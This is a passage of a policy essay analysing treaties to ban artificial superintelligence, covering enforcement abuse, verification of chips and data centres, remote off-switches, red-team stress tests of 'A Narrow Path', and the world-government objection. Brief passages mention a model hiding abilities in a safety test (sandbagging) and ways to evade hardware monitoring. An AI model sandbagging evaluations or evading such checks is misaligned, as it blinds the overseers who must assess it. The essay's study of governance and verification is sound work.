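Leaving as a group would help only a little, because fifty departing states would all have to give up their chips and could not pool them to build an independent industry. States might do better to bargain before they join. The founders need the cooperation of the Netherlands, for example, because the chip-machine maker ASML is based there. The Netherlands could refuse to sign until the founders accepted an independent tribunal. After joining, it could leave only by giving up its chipmaking equipment as well as its chips, so its threat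 to leave would be less convincing.

The founders would be harder to restrain. The treaty would require the United States to surrender its chips like any other member, but only China could try to force it to, at the risk of war. An American threat to leave would be credible and would probably win concessions that an Indonesian threat would not.

Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for making it difficult to leave the treaty. One exit could restart the race, and a treaty that let members leave with their chips might not last long. But because of their rule, other states need some protection while they remain members.

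### Rivalry in place of a court

The best reply to these cases is that the United States and China would restrain each other more effectively than any court, which would have no intelligence service or economic power of its own. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to alliances between rivals who faced a common threat, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. These allies cooperated without trusting each other, and the parties to the draft could do the same. If the United States falsely claimed to have found a secret ASI project to justify a strike, Chinese intelligence might expose the lie, and China's economy is large enough for it to punish the United States without India's help.

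MIRI also argues that if countries built an "off switch" for AI together, it would help prevent authoritarian lock-in. The claim is plausible if the alternative is one government or company in sole control of ASI, because two governments that distrust each other are less likely to agree on a plan for permanent rule than one government is to adopt one. Their distrust would also protect each country's companies. For example, American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors use the treaty to steal from Nvidia.

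Rivalry protects third countries less well. China might ignore the strike on Indonesia if the United States agreed to ignore a Chinese strike somewhere else. Churchill and Stalin made a similar bargain during the wartime alliance that MIRI cites. In October 1944, they agreed on how much influence each would have in several Balkan countries, without asking those countries. The founders could agree even more easily to the wider research ban, since it would hurt neither of them very much. Tsebelis's theory also suggests that the strength of the check would depend on relations between the two governments. When they were hostile, they would agree on very little, and most attempts to expand the mandate would fail. If relations improved, they could agree on more, and the other members would have less protection.

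*The Coalition* observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat that produced them. A ban on ASI could still continue indefinitely, because no event comparable to the public surrenders that ended the Second World War would show that ASI had become safe to build. The two governments would have to judge whether the threat was over, and under MIRI's rules either could insist that it was not.

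The second part of the reply is that a body that outsiders could block might fail to stop ASI. The earlier draft let any member block an amendment. If each of 150 members had a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78 percent. Most amendments would fail, including urgent ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* discusses a similar choice about a joint laboratory. It describes its preferred design as less vulnerable to stalemate in the UN Security Council than a UN-led project, but also less legitimate.

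This is a good argument against giving every state a veto over enforcement, but a much weaker one against letting other states judge an action afterwards or limiting how long an unapproved order can last. Several safeguards of this kind would barely slow the enforcer.

### Repairs and their price

A recusal rule would help with the strike on Indonesia only if several members judged it and decided by majority vote. In a council of two, the United States would have to step aside and China would judge the strike alone. China could condemn a justified strike and then, under Article XI, require the United States to give up AI hardware. The United States would not sign a treaty that allowed this. In a larger council that still decided by consensus, recusal would remove the attacker's veto but leave its allies' vetoes in place.

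An outside tribunal could supply both. The members could agree on a list of judges from states not on the Council, and a panel of five, chosen by lot, would review each Protective Action within thirty days. The panel could hear secret evidence in private but would have to publish its verdict. It could not stop a strike or order anyone to surrender chips. If it condemned a strike, the other members' promise not to impose sanctions would no longer apply.

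Such a tribunal would have no police, but it could still make punishment more likely. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) treats legal order partly as a problem of coordination. India would learn from a public verdict that the strike was illegal, and that Indonesia and everyone else had heard the same verdict. This could raise India's estimate of *q* above one third. The verdict would not cancel the offer of chips worth 2.5 units, so a rich attacker could still buy some governments' silence. Judges might also be mistaken, or afraid of the countries they were judging. But the tribunal would not delay a real emergency operation, and each founder would gain a way to embarrass the other. Even without a tribunal, the negotiators could restore the earlier draft's requirement that the council report its reviews of force to all members.

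A bar on repeated emergency orders would be an even smaller change. One sentence could forbid the Director-General from issuing an order with substantially the same effect within a year unless the Council approved. In a real emergency, a deadlocked Council might then let a necessary limit lapse after thirty days. The drafters already accepted that risk when they wrote the thirty-day rule, so the bar would only make the rule work as they seem to have intended.

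The rule for ratifying amendments needs more careful design, because the earlier draft's was too strict. Under its fast route, an amendment the council recommended took effect unless any state rejected it within 90 days. The negotiators could keep the 90 days but require objections from a third of the members to block an amendment. In a coalition of 150, India would then need 49 allies to stop the wider research ban, which is hard but possible. The one-third threshold could apply only to amendments that widen the mandate, so the CTB could still change technical limits quickly.

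This would create a loophole unless the negotiators also changed the emergency procedure. The Director-General can redraw the boundaries of restricted research by emergency order, and the Council can approve the order for an indefinite period. The two governments could therefore widen the research ban without proposing an amendment. To prevent this, an emergency change to the research boundaries could lapse after six months unless it had also survived the members' 90-day vote. Ratification would still let a group of fifty states threaten to object unless the founders paid them, and a dangerous line of research might stay legal if they carried out the threat.

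A departing state could get better terms if a neutral country held its chips, switched off, while the tribunal considered whether the Council had abused its powers. If the tribunal found abuse, the state would get its chips back or receive compensation. Compensation would often be better, because AI chips are usually out of date within a few years. Custody alone would not weaken the ban, because chips that nobody can switch on cannot train an ASI. Returning the chips to a state that had left the agreement for good might weaken it, so that state should receive money instead.

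One government's refusal to lift the ban is the hardest of the four cases to fix without serious drawbacks. The treaty could let two-thirds of the members end the ban if an independent scientific panel found that ASI was safe to build. This would override a selfish veto, but also a correct one, and a single mistake could be fatal. A more cautious rule would keep the veto but require any government that used it to publish its reasons every three years, and the panel to answer publicly. The government could still refuse indefinitely, but it would have to defend its reasons to scientists who could test them, and other states could more easily agree on whether to pressure it.

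## Whether monitoring can be confined to computing hardware

A tribunal or a ratification vote would restrain an enforcer that already has extensive information about others. A treaty could also prevent abuse by limiting the information the enforcer collects. Under compute-only verification, the enforcing body checks compliance by monitoring chips and data centres, not people or research. For example, an interior ministry that never receives a list of AI researchers cannot compare it with photographs of a demonstration.

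Hardware suits this approach because a few companies own most of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Scher and colleagues set their limit for undeclared clusters at sixteen H100s partly so that hobbyists would stay below it. Their draft asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips but does not require a register of every chip.

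*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold, covering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The paper suggests that this narrow scope may be an advantage because it limits government overreach. Few hospitals, newspapers or university departments own that many chips, but many of them rent computing from companies that do, so their privacy depends on what inspectors can learn inside a large data centre.

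### What the methods reveal about users

Suppose a newspaper rents chips in a data centre near Warsaw to run an AI model that searches leaked government documents. The newspaper isn't training a model, so the enforcer has no reason to be interested in it.

The enforcing body would learn very little from a chip register about a newspaper that uses a data centre company's chips. The register would record who owns the chips, how many there are and where they are, so the entry would name the data centre company. Baker and colleagues note that a hostile state could use ownership records to choose military targets, but they consider them much less sensitive than records of use.

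Sensors that measure power and heat show how hard chips are working and when. They may distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but they cannot show what a user typed. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would be even less intrusive. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a model does. A newspaper, for example, could keep using its model, and nobody would have to look at its work to know that the chips were not training a large one.

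A network tap, which copies a sample of the data passing between chips, is more intrusive. It helps inspectors only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key, and the tap could then pick up parts of the leaked documents.

Inspectors can also check an operator's declaration of what its chips did by rerunning a randomly chosen piece of the work on chips they trust and seeing whether the results match. Rerunning part of a training run requires the code, the data and the unfinished model. Rerunning the newspaper's work would require the reporters' questions and the documents. Baker and colleagues include users' prompts and the model's answers in the data that operators would have to declare, although they want technology to keep inspectors from reading them.

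Depending on their design, controls built into the chips could log all of a chip's activity for later analysis, or they could reveal almost nothing beyond a signed certificate that the chip had run only permitted work.

### Checking without reading

The most promising privacy technology lets inspectors get an answer without seeing the underlying material. In one version, the two sides build a small, isolated computing centre together. The inspecting side supplies the machines so that it can trust the results, while the inspected side controls the building and everything that leaves it, so it can trust that nobody takes a copy of its model. The machines run the agreed tests on the data and output a result such as "compliant".

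Confidential computing is meant to do the same thing inside a chip. Each side supplies encrypted data that only an agreed program can open, and the hardware confirms that this program produced the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools of this kind could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), an earlier and larger study, examines several possible agreements and ways to verify them. It uses pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. Baker and colleagues cite the study for the idea of physically isolating volunteer auditors,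 so that they could examine sensitive material without passing it on. They also suggest that, if AI systems become reliable enough, they could serve as auditors, and the two sides could wipe their memory afterwards.

Limiting the output to a few words protects a company's model better than it protects a person, because a model contains far too much information to be leaked that way. But if an inspector's government secretly added a test for whether the files include the minister's letter of 4 March, a "yes" could be enough to identify the newspaper's source. The data centre could prevent this by reading every test before it runs, but Baker and colleagues point out that knowing the tests in advance makes them easier to cheat. A possible compromise is to show the tests to a third party that both sides trust.

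Rivals cannot yet rely on any of this technology. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify large projects. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors combined with reruns. Cheats could probably get round all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. In 2024 alone, security researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of the relevant chip features. A flaw in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

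The other three ways are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering, which states could begin using almost immediately. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely most heavily on people in its first years, and gentler methods would become available later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that a competent government could not secretly defeat, and they think fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. In the meantime, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. Their draft directs the CTB to develop better tools but does not require it to give up an intrusive method once a gentler one works, a requirement negotiators could add.

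Sensor precision is a further problem at MIRI's low thresholds. Even if sensors could account for 99 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the missing 1 percent would equal the work of 1,000 chips. By MIRI's figures, that many H100s could exceed its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Baker and colleagues recommend external sensors mainly where a small amount of undeclared work would not be a serious concern. To enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, inspectors would also need to restrict the connections between chips or examine the code.

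### Finding the chips that nobody declared

All these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable even under lower limits, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories can make new ones. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as sites get smaller.

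A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100s, and that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if a government worked hard to conceal them. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

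MIRI's limit is 625 times smaller than that. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be hard to see from above but, as calculated earlier, could break the training ban in under two weeks. A site with 100 chips would need about four months. There are enough untraced chips to fill many such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of company records might leave roughly a million unaccounted for, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

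Searching electricity records for smaller computing sites brings more people under scrutiny. Loads of 10 megawatts belong to large industrial customers, data centres and a few big campuses. A 100-chip site uses about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts before cooling, so a utility looking for loads of that size would also have to check small businesses such as bakeries.

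Human sources can fill some of the gap. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful to foreign inspectors only for sites of 10,000 chips or more, but rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for sites of every size down to 16 chips. Smaller clusters are harder to find, so the proposed timetable allows more time to register them. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years to register the rest.

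A whistleblower programme is much less intrusive than an interview programme because it relies only on people who choose to speak. It may also be enough to detect large secret projects, since these need technicians, suppliers and builders as well as researchers, and any of them could report the project. The search for hidden chips could also shrink over time. If the treaty requires all new chips to be tracked, inspectors need to find only those that existed when it began, and AI chips usually last only a few years. Better training methods would reduce this advantage by making old chips more useful.

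Negotiators could also choose looser limits. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the ceiling on a single training run ranges from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*. *A Narrow Path* also caps cluster speed at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Satellites can find sites of roughly that size, and a site running at the maximum speed would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at this level could leave small organisations almost entirely alone, but it would permit training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI considers acceptable.

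### How long a limit on chips would last

Even if inspectors found every chip, better training methods would gradually make a fixed chip limit less useful. MIRI's sixteen-chip limit depends on how long such a cluster takes to train a model. Sixteen chips can reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, and few people would run a secret project that long to produce one forbidden model.

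If better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts ln *M* / ln *r* years. With the threefold improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years. To keep the same control over what people can build unobserved, the enforcing body would have to lower the sixteen-chip limit to a single chip after 2.5 years. One H100 costs about $30,000, so the register would then include small companies, many laboratories and some enthusiasts.

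More recent estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with less computation. It finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but describes its data as limited and its method as quite unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, or about 2.3-fold a year if spread evenly. This total is well below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

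| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Hundredfold margin lasts | Sixteen-chip limit must fall to one chip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 2.3-fold | Total gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, spread evenly | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
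| 6-fold | High end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

Progress has come in jumps, which the smooth rates in the table hide. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to one change, replacing an older design with the transformer, on which today's language models are built. It estimates a 352-fold gain from that change for training runs of about 10²² FLOP. Another jump of that size would use up the hundredfold margin at once, and counting chips would give no warning of it.

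The same study gives some reason to worry less about small clusters, because it finds that the benefit of new methods depends on the size of the training run and that the transformer's advantage grows with size. People with sixteen chips may therefore gain less from new ideas than the headline figures suggest.

The disagreement between these estimates matters a lot for a five-year pause but very little for a ban lasting decades. Even if the required computation fell by only half each year, it would fall about a millionfold in twenty years. A single H100 could then do in about sixteen minutes what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress would probably reach some limit before then, but treaty drafters cannot rely on that.

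Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing violations of this kind indefinitely is "likely unviable". They would use verification to give governments time to understand the newest AI and prepare defences before it spread. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would ever be enough against ASI, because some attacks may always take fewer resources than the protection against them. How much monitoring a treaty needs depends largely on whether defences could be enough. A government that wants a few years to prepare can rely mainly on monitoring hardware once it has found most of the chips. One that wants to prevent ASI for decades must also slow the improvement in methods, which come from people.

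### From chips to researchers

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary if ordinary computers are to be left unmonitored.

The number of people affected depends on whom the enforcing body counts. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading AI models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, and those with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions.

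Watching 5,000 people is a smaller intrusion than watching every computer owner, but it is much more intense for those 5,000. Suppose a researcher in Lyon published a paper on efficient training in 2025 and now uses AI to detect crop disease. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview her because of her earlier work, and the CTB could track her employment. If her new employer used to be an AI laboratory, or if its work was hard to distinguish from forbidden research, the two governments could place auditors there. Intelligence agencies could look for anything she and her colleagues had not disclosed. The draft sets no date after which her 2025 paper would stop being grounds for monitoring her.

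The argument for this trade depends on how much the research ban slows progress. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the hundredfold margin would last about 17 years instead of 4, and the sixteen-chip limit would not have to fall to one chip for more than ten years, which would greatly benefit ordinary computer owners. If it cut the improvement only to twofold, the margin would last less than seven years, and small computers would soon have to be monitored as well as researchers. Nobody knows which is more likely. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as a question for future work.

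Two features of research make the second outcome more plausible. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, and inspectors would struggle to find such a group. The number of people worth watching would also grow as dangerous models required fewer chips. Only the staff of a few companies can build a model that requires 100,000 chips, but a capable graduate student might be able to build one that requires sixteen. The list of 5,000 people could grow to 70,000 without any change in the treaty's purpose.

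Baker and colleagues mention the less personal option of restricting algorithmic experiments that use a lot of computing power. Inspectors at data centres could enforce such a rule without knowing any researcher's name. It would allow people to think, publish and test ideas on a few chips, so it would slow progress less than MIRI's ban, but it might be enough for a pause of several years. Baker and colleagues also decline to recommend research into better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable, because governments could easily abuse the detectors.

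If negotiators choose a research ban, they could write MIRI's justification for it into the treaty. A clause could forbid all monitoring of consumer computers and prevent the CTB from removing this protection by changing a technical definition. The ban would still restrict researchers, but everyone else would receive the protection that is supposed to justify it. The clause might one day prevent the detection of a dangerous project on a home computer, so its supporters would need to believe that the research ban was working.

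### When AI systems do the research

Verification confined to computing hardware works best when training is the only dangerous use of a chip. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance ASI, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change if AI systems could automate much of AI development. A treaty would then have to control the use of models as well as their creation, and they expect this broader control to be more invasive.

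That change no longer looks remote. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in an open letter quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. If a model can invent better training methods, monitoring would have to cover more people than the researcher in Lyon, because anyone could begin a banned experiment by typing a series of questions into a chatbot.

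To stop this, somebody has to examine what people ask. AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, and they could also look for forbidden AI research. The effect on privacy would depend on where the results go. A company could automatically refuse a request and tell nobody, but an enforcing body would probably want reports, at least of repeated attempts. The same software could also search for other subjects with a small change to its instructions. The newspaper in Warsaw would then have reason to worry about what it asked, even though it had never trained a model.

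Automation would also weaken some of the alternatives. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing and interviews work because large AI projects involve many people, such as the 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and the 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If a future project needs a dozen people and many AI agents, fewer people will know enough to report it. Data centres will still need builders and maintenance workers, but those workers may not know what the machines are doing.

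Monitoring is easier to confine to hardware if a treaty begins while the available models are less capable, and Scher and colleagues use this to argue for acting early. For the same reason, a treaty designed around the models of 2025 could need much broader powers if governments adopted it several years later.

### Who holds the off switch

Some proposed hardware would let the enforcing body stop a chip from working, which is a much greater power than monitoring it. Koopmanschap and Barten think known chips can be controlled reliably because, as a last resort, the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from one point. MIRI's draft would move small clusters into larger sites, so a single decision to cut the power could affect a hospital, a bank and a newspaper whose chips are in the same building.

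Cutting the power at the site normally requires some cooperation from the people there or their government, which acts as a check. If American and Chinese inspectors ordered the Warsaw centre to close without good reason, Poland could refuse them access to the switch and demand an explanation. If the switch were remote, Poland could object only after the chips had stopped.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes operating licences as one possible way to restrict chips to running finished models. Unlike a chip with an off switch, a licensed chip stops working unless someone renews its licence. MIRI's notes suggest a version in which several parties must approve each renewal, so that they could disable the chips of a country that left the treaty.

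Requiring several approvals protects a chip's owner from abuse only when the approvals are needed to turn the chip off. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 10 percent chance in a given year of wanting to stop a harmless data centre for selfish reasons. The chance of abuse that year is 1 percent if both must approve a shutdown, but 19 percent if both must approve renewing the chips' permission to run, because either can then stop the chips by refusing.

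The order reverses when the danger is real. If each government has a 90 percent chance of recognising a secret ASI project and acting against it, a switch that requires both to act would work 81 percent of the time, and a licence that either could refuse would work 99 percent of the time. People will therefore prefer the licence if they fear ASI most and the switch if they mainly fear the enforcer. However, both governments might rely on the same intelligence or make a deal, so requiring two approvals would help less than these figures suggest.

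Whoever holds the cryptographic keys can remotely deactivate the chips. MIRI's draft gives this power to the Executive Council, which normally acts by consensus, but does not settle who would hold the keys. If two governments each had a complete key, either could shut down chips without the other's consent, whereas giving each half a key would force them to act together. The company that sells a chip usually approves the software that controls it. For most AI chips that is Nvidia, an American company, so unless the treaty moved the keys elsewhere, the American government would have an advantage that the text does not mention.

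Splitting the key between the two founders would protect each from the other, but it would not protect Poland from the two acting together. For that, somebody outside the Council, such as the tribunal proposed earlier, would have to hold a third share, and a shutdown would have to require all three. The third keyholder could be slow or mistaken in an emergency, but inspectors could still ask the host country to cut the power by hand while they waited.

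Adding keyholders to a remote switch does not help if an outsider can hack it. A flaw in the switch could let a criminal or a hostile state disable thousands of data centres at once. For monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides have examined, and no internet connection, so that nobody could easily message many devices at once. A remote switch needs some connection of this kind to work, which is a good reason to install as few switches as possible.

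Baker and colleagues also describe a licensing system that informs inspectors without giving them a veto. The inspected country would keep a small, known set of chips that license all its other chips, and inspectors would watch every request. If Poland licensed 5,000 undeclared chips, the inspectors would see it. They could not switch off the hospital's chips to gain leverage in a trade dispute, but they also could not stop a real violation, and would have to rely on sanctions or force. A treaty could use this system for chips that only run finished models, and reserve the three-key switch for the few sites capable of large training runs.

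## Stress tests and published criticism of the plans

Splitting the keys to an off switch works only if the keyholders are independent of one another. *A Narrow Path* also relies on independence, because it calls for every country to create a regulator that politicians cannot direct. In June 2025, Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in the plan. ControlAI, which produced the plan, co-hosted the event.

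In a policy sprint such as this one, participants write up a problem very quickly and reviewers comment on the result. The sprint opened on 13 June, and one entry is dated 14 June. Apart Research says its model has "a wide entry and a narrow exit", meaning that many people can take part but only the most promising work gets further support. It reports that more than 6,000 people have joined its 55 events and that these have led to 22 peer-reviewed papers.

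A sprint entry is closer to a first draft than to a finished study, but it is still useful if it reveals a way the plan could fail that the planners missed. The exercise doesn't show how likely that failure is, because no participant has to resist a minister's pressure or hide a real data centre.

### How A Narrow Path might fare in China

With Apart's support, one entry grew into a longer study of how the plan would work in China. Its author thinks research on AI treaties too often treats a country as a single actor, so the study looks at what regulators, local officials, companies and national leaders would each gain by bending the rules.

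The author considers independent regulators unrealistic in a one-party state and expects oversight to weaken gradually. A regulator overlooks one under-reported training run, then accepts a safety test in which a model hid some of its abilities. Eventually a leading laboratory is heading towards ASI, and the regulator either doesn't know or is helping. The author cites as evidence China's failed attempts to regulate its power industry independently in the early 2000s, and the case of Ant Group, a financial technology company. In 2020, the authorities stopped Ant's stock market debut at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation.

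The Ant case suggests a different danger from the leniency that worries the author. The state was harsh towards a company whose founder had annoyed it. Officials also had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, so their motives were probably mixed. Under *A Narrow Path*, a government in the same position could revoke an AI company's licence and say that it was preventing human extinction.

Even a determined national regulator would depend on local officials, whose careers benefit from growth and investment. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that had become a source of local pride.

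Companies might also evade the rules on their own. In the author's scenario, a laboratory uses grey-market chips to train several models, each small enough to avoid the licensing rules, and then merges them into a much more capable system. The merging step is doubtful, because merging small models usually gains much less than training one large model. But grey-market chips and false records would be enough to hide an ordinary training run. The author expects little resistance from inside Chinese firms, and cites the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps.

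Finally, the national government itself might defect. China has a strong reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but it would lose less by leaving as its own chipmaking improves. In one version of the study, China breaks the treaty in secret and the United States responds in kind. In another, either country might move first. The second version fits the author's reasoning better, since the United States already depends less on others for AI technology and so has less to lose by leaving. *A Narrow Path* addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, after countries have set up national controls.

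### Remedies that strengthen the Party

The author thinks true independence is out of reach in China, so the study recommends aiming for competence, transparency and oversight. Its model is the country's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The author suggests countering local interference with more central control, and evasion with the Communist Party committees already inside technology companies and research institutes.

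There is some evidence that this could improve compliance. The author cites research that associates greater Party involvement with more transparent food safety regulation. But the author is unsure whether to extend the approach to AI and acknowledges that central control fits badly with the usual principles of independent regulation.

Independence protects a regulator against two opposite kinds of political pressure. A minister may want to shield a company that has broken the rules, or to punish one that has kept them. Party committees could make shielding harder, at least while national leaders supported the ban, but they would make unjustified punishment easier. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains only legal models, and one of its scientists signs a petition against censorship. A Party official assigned to report illegal training can also report the petition, and the regulator, which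 is not independent, cannot refuse an order to close the laboratory.

International inspectors might not notice, because their job would be to find illegal training, and in Hangzhou there was none. Without requiring China to change its political system, a treaty could make each national regulator publish the technical grounds for every penalty, such as the size of the training run, and have the inspectors compare these with their own records. If the regulator claimed that the Hangzhou laboratory had exceeded a limit, the inspectors could say publicly that it had not. The government could still close the laboratory under another law, but it could less easily use the treaty as an excuse.

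### What the stress tests left out

Gideon Daniel Giftson's entry, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, examined all six of the plan's policies. Giftson found vague definitions, technically weak rules about what AI systems may be capable of, too few incentives for states to join, and no planning for rare disasters. The entry's reviewer praised its points about incentives and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

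Giftson's finding that the licensing system is inequitable bears on abuse of power. Requirements that a large American company could meet with its existing lawyers might keep a start-up in Dhaka out of the market, giving the large company a reason to lobby for stricter ones. But Giftson's main proposals would give the enforcer more to do. They include oversight that begins with chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.

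Both entries therefore mostly test whether somebody could evade the ban. That is a natural reading of the task, because the plan defines success as preventing ASI for 20 years. By that standard, the plan would succeed even if a government used AI licences to ruin its critics, as long as nobody built ASI. War games seem to have had a similar focus. A critic of MIRI's draft, who prefers a controlled slowdown to a halt, reported that such regimes often broke down when he and his colleagues simulated them, and he favoured making them harder to leave. That makes sense if ASI is the only danger, but it would also trap states that wanted to leave because of abuse.

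An exercise to find ways to abuse a treaty would be easy to organise. One team could play an interior minister who wants to destroy a newspaper's AI supplier without breaking any of the treaty's rules. Another could play the supplier, using only the appeals and complaints the treaty allows. Each time the minister won, the drafters would learn which clause to change.

Readers of MIRI's draft have raised similar questions informally online. One summarised its research ban as a committee that decides what counts as dangerous research and then forbids it. A member of MIRI's team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details of that article. Another reader asked why a superpower would give power to an outside body if it could never take that power back. The reply was that states would have little reason to leave because they might lose access to AI chips, but that the team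 lacked expertise on withdrawal and had little confidence in the specific terms. These answers suggest that governments should treat both articles as unfinished.

### The world-government objection

Some critics object to any lasting global ban, however well it is drafted. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) claims that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". Belrose considers such a tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself, and refers readers to Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope for the fuller case.

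The argument starts from the MIRI drafters' own statement that a ban must bind every country and may have to last for decades. It holds that only a body able to inspect and overpower any state could guarantee this, and that such a body would be close to a world government. Past tyrannies have often ended through defeat in war or competition with freer neighbours. A tyrant who captured a world government would face neither, and the victims would have nowhere to flee.

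The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a more general version of this objection in a 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Surviving it might require extremely effective policing of individuals and strong global governance, and Bostrom recognised that both could bring dangers, including oppression. Enforcing an ASI ban would come closer to this policing of individuals as better training methods made it possible to train dangerous models on smaller computers. The objection therefore grows stronger the longer a ban lasts, unless restrictions on research slow those methods down.

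Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) concentrates on how long a pause might last. (He is not Peter Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's draft.) He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delays its spread by more than ten years and has no fixed, predictable end. He also lists moratoriums that may never end, including those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. Some supporters of a pause agree that it would have no set end date. One has written that any realistic global pause would last until there was a worldwide consensus for lifting it.

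Barnett's examples support the claim that bans can last, but they also suggest that a lasting ban doesn't need a world government. The 1963 treaty against above-ground nuclear tests, for example, has not led to one. The comparison is imperfect, since a nuclear explosion is easy to detect and few people profit from one, while a company might earn billions by breaking a ban on ASI. An ASI ban would therefore need more intrusive enforcement, but not necessarily by a body that also taxes people, runs schools and commands every army.

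Another critic, reviewing the case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that a treaty could never achieve what its supporters want. He wrote that a measure equal to the threat would be to create a world government first, which he thought almost impossible. Together with Belrose's argument, this creates a dilemma in which a weak treaty fails to stop ASI and a strong one threatens freedom. Supporters of a ban have to show that a treaty somewhere in between could avoid both problems.

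Other writers object to particular tools. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (morningstar-daemon, 2025) summarises a critique that calls an earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" because of its chip tracking, centralised data centres and built-in off switches. The critique warns of corruption and abuse, but it lists powers without showing who could misuse them or what would prevent the misuse. Some campaigners for a ban share this worry. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori, a ControlAI employee writing in a personal capacity, names "eternal dictatorship", along with war and extinction, as a way in which most AI strategies fail.

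### Whether a race would concentrate power more

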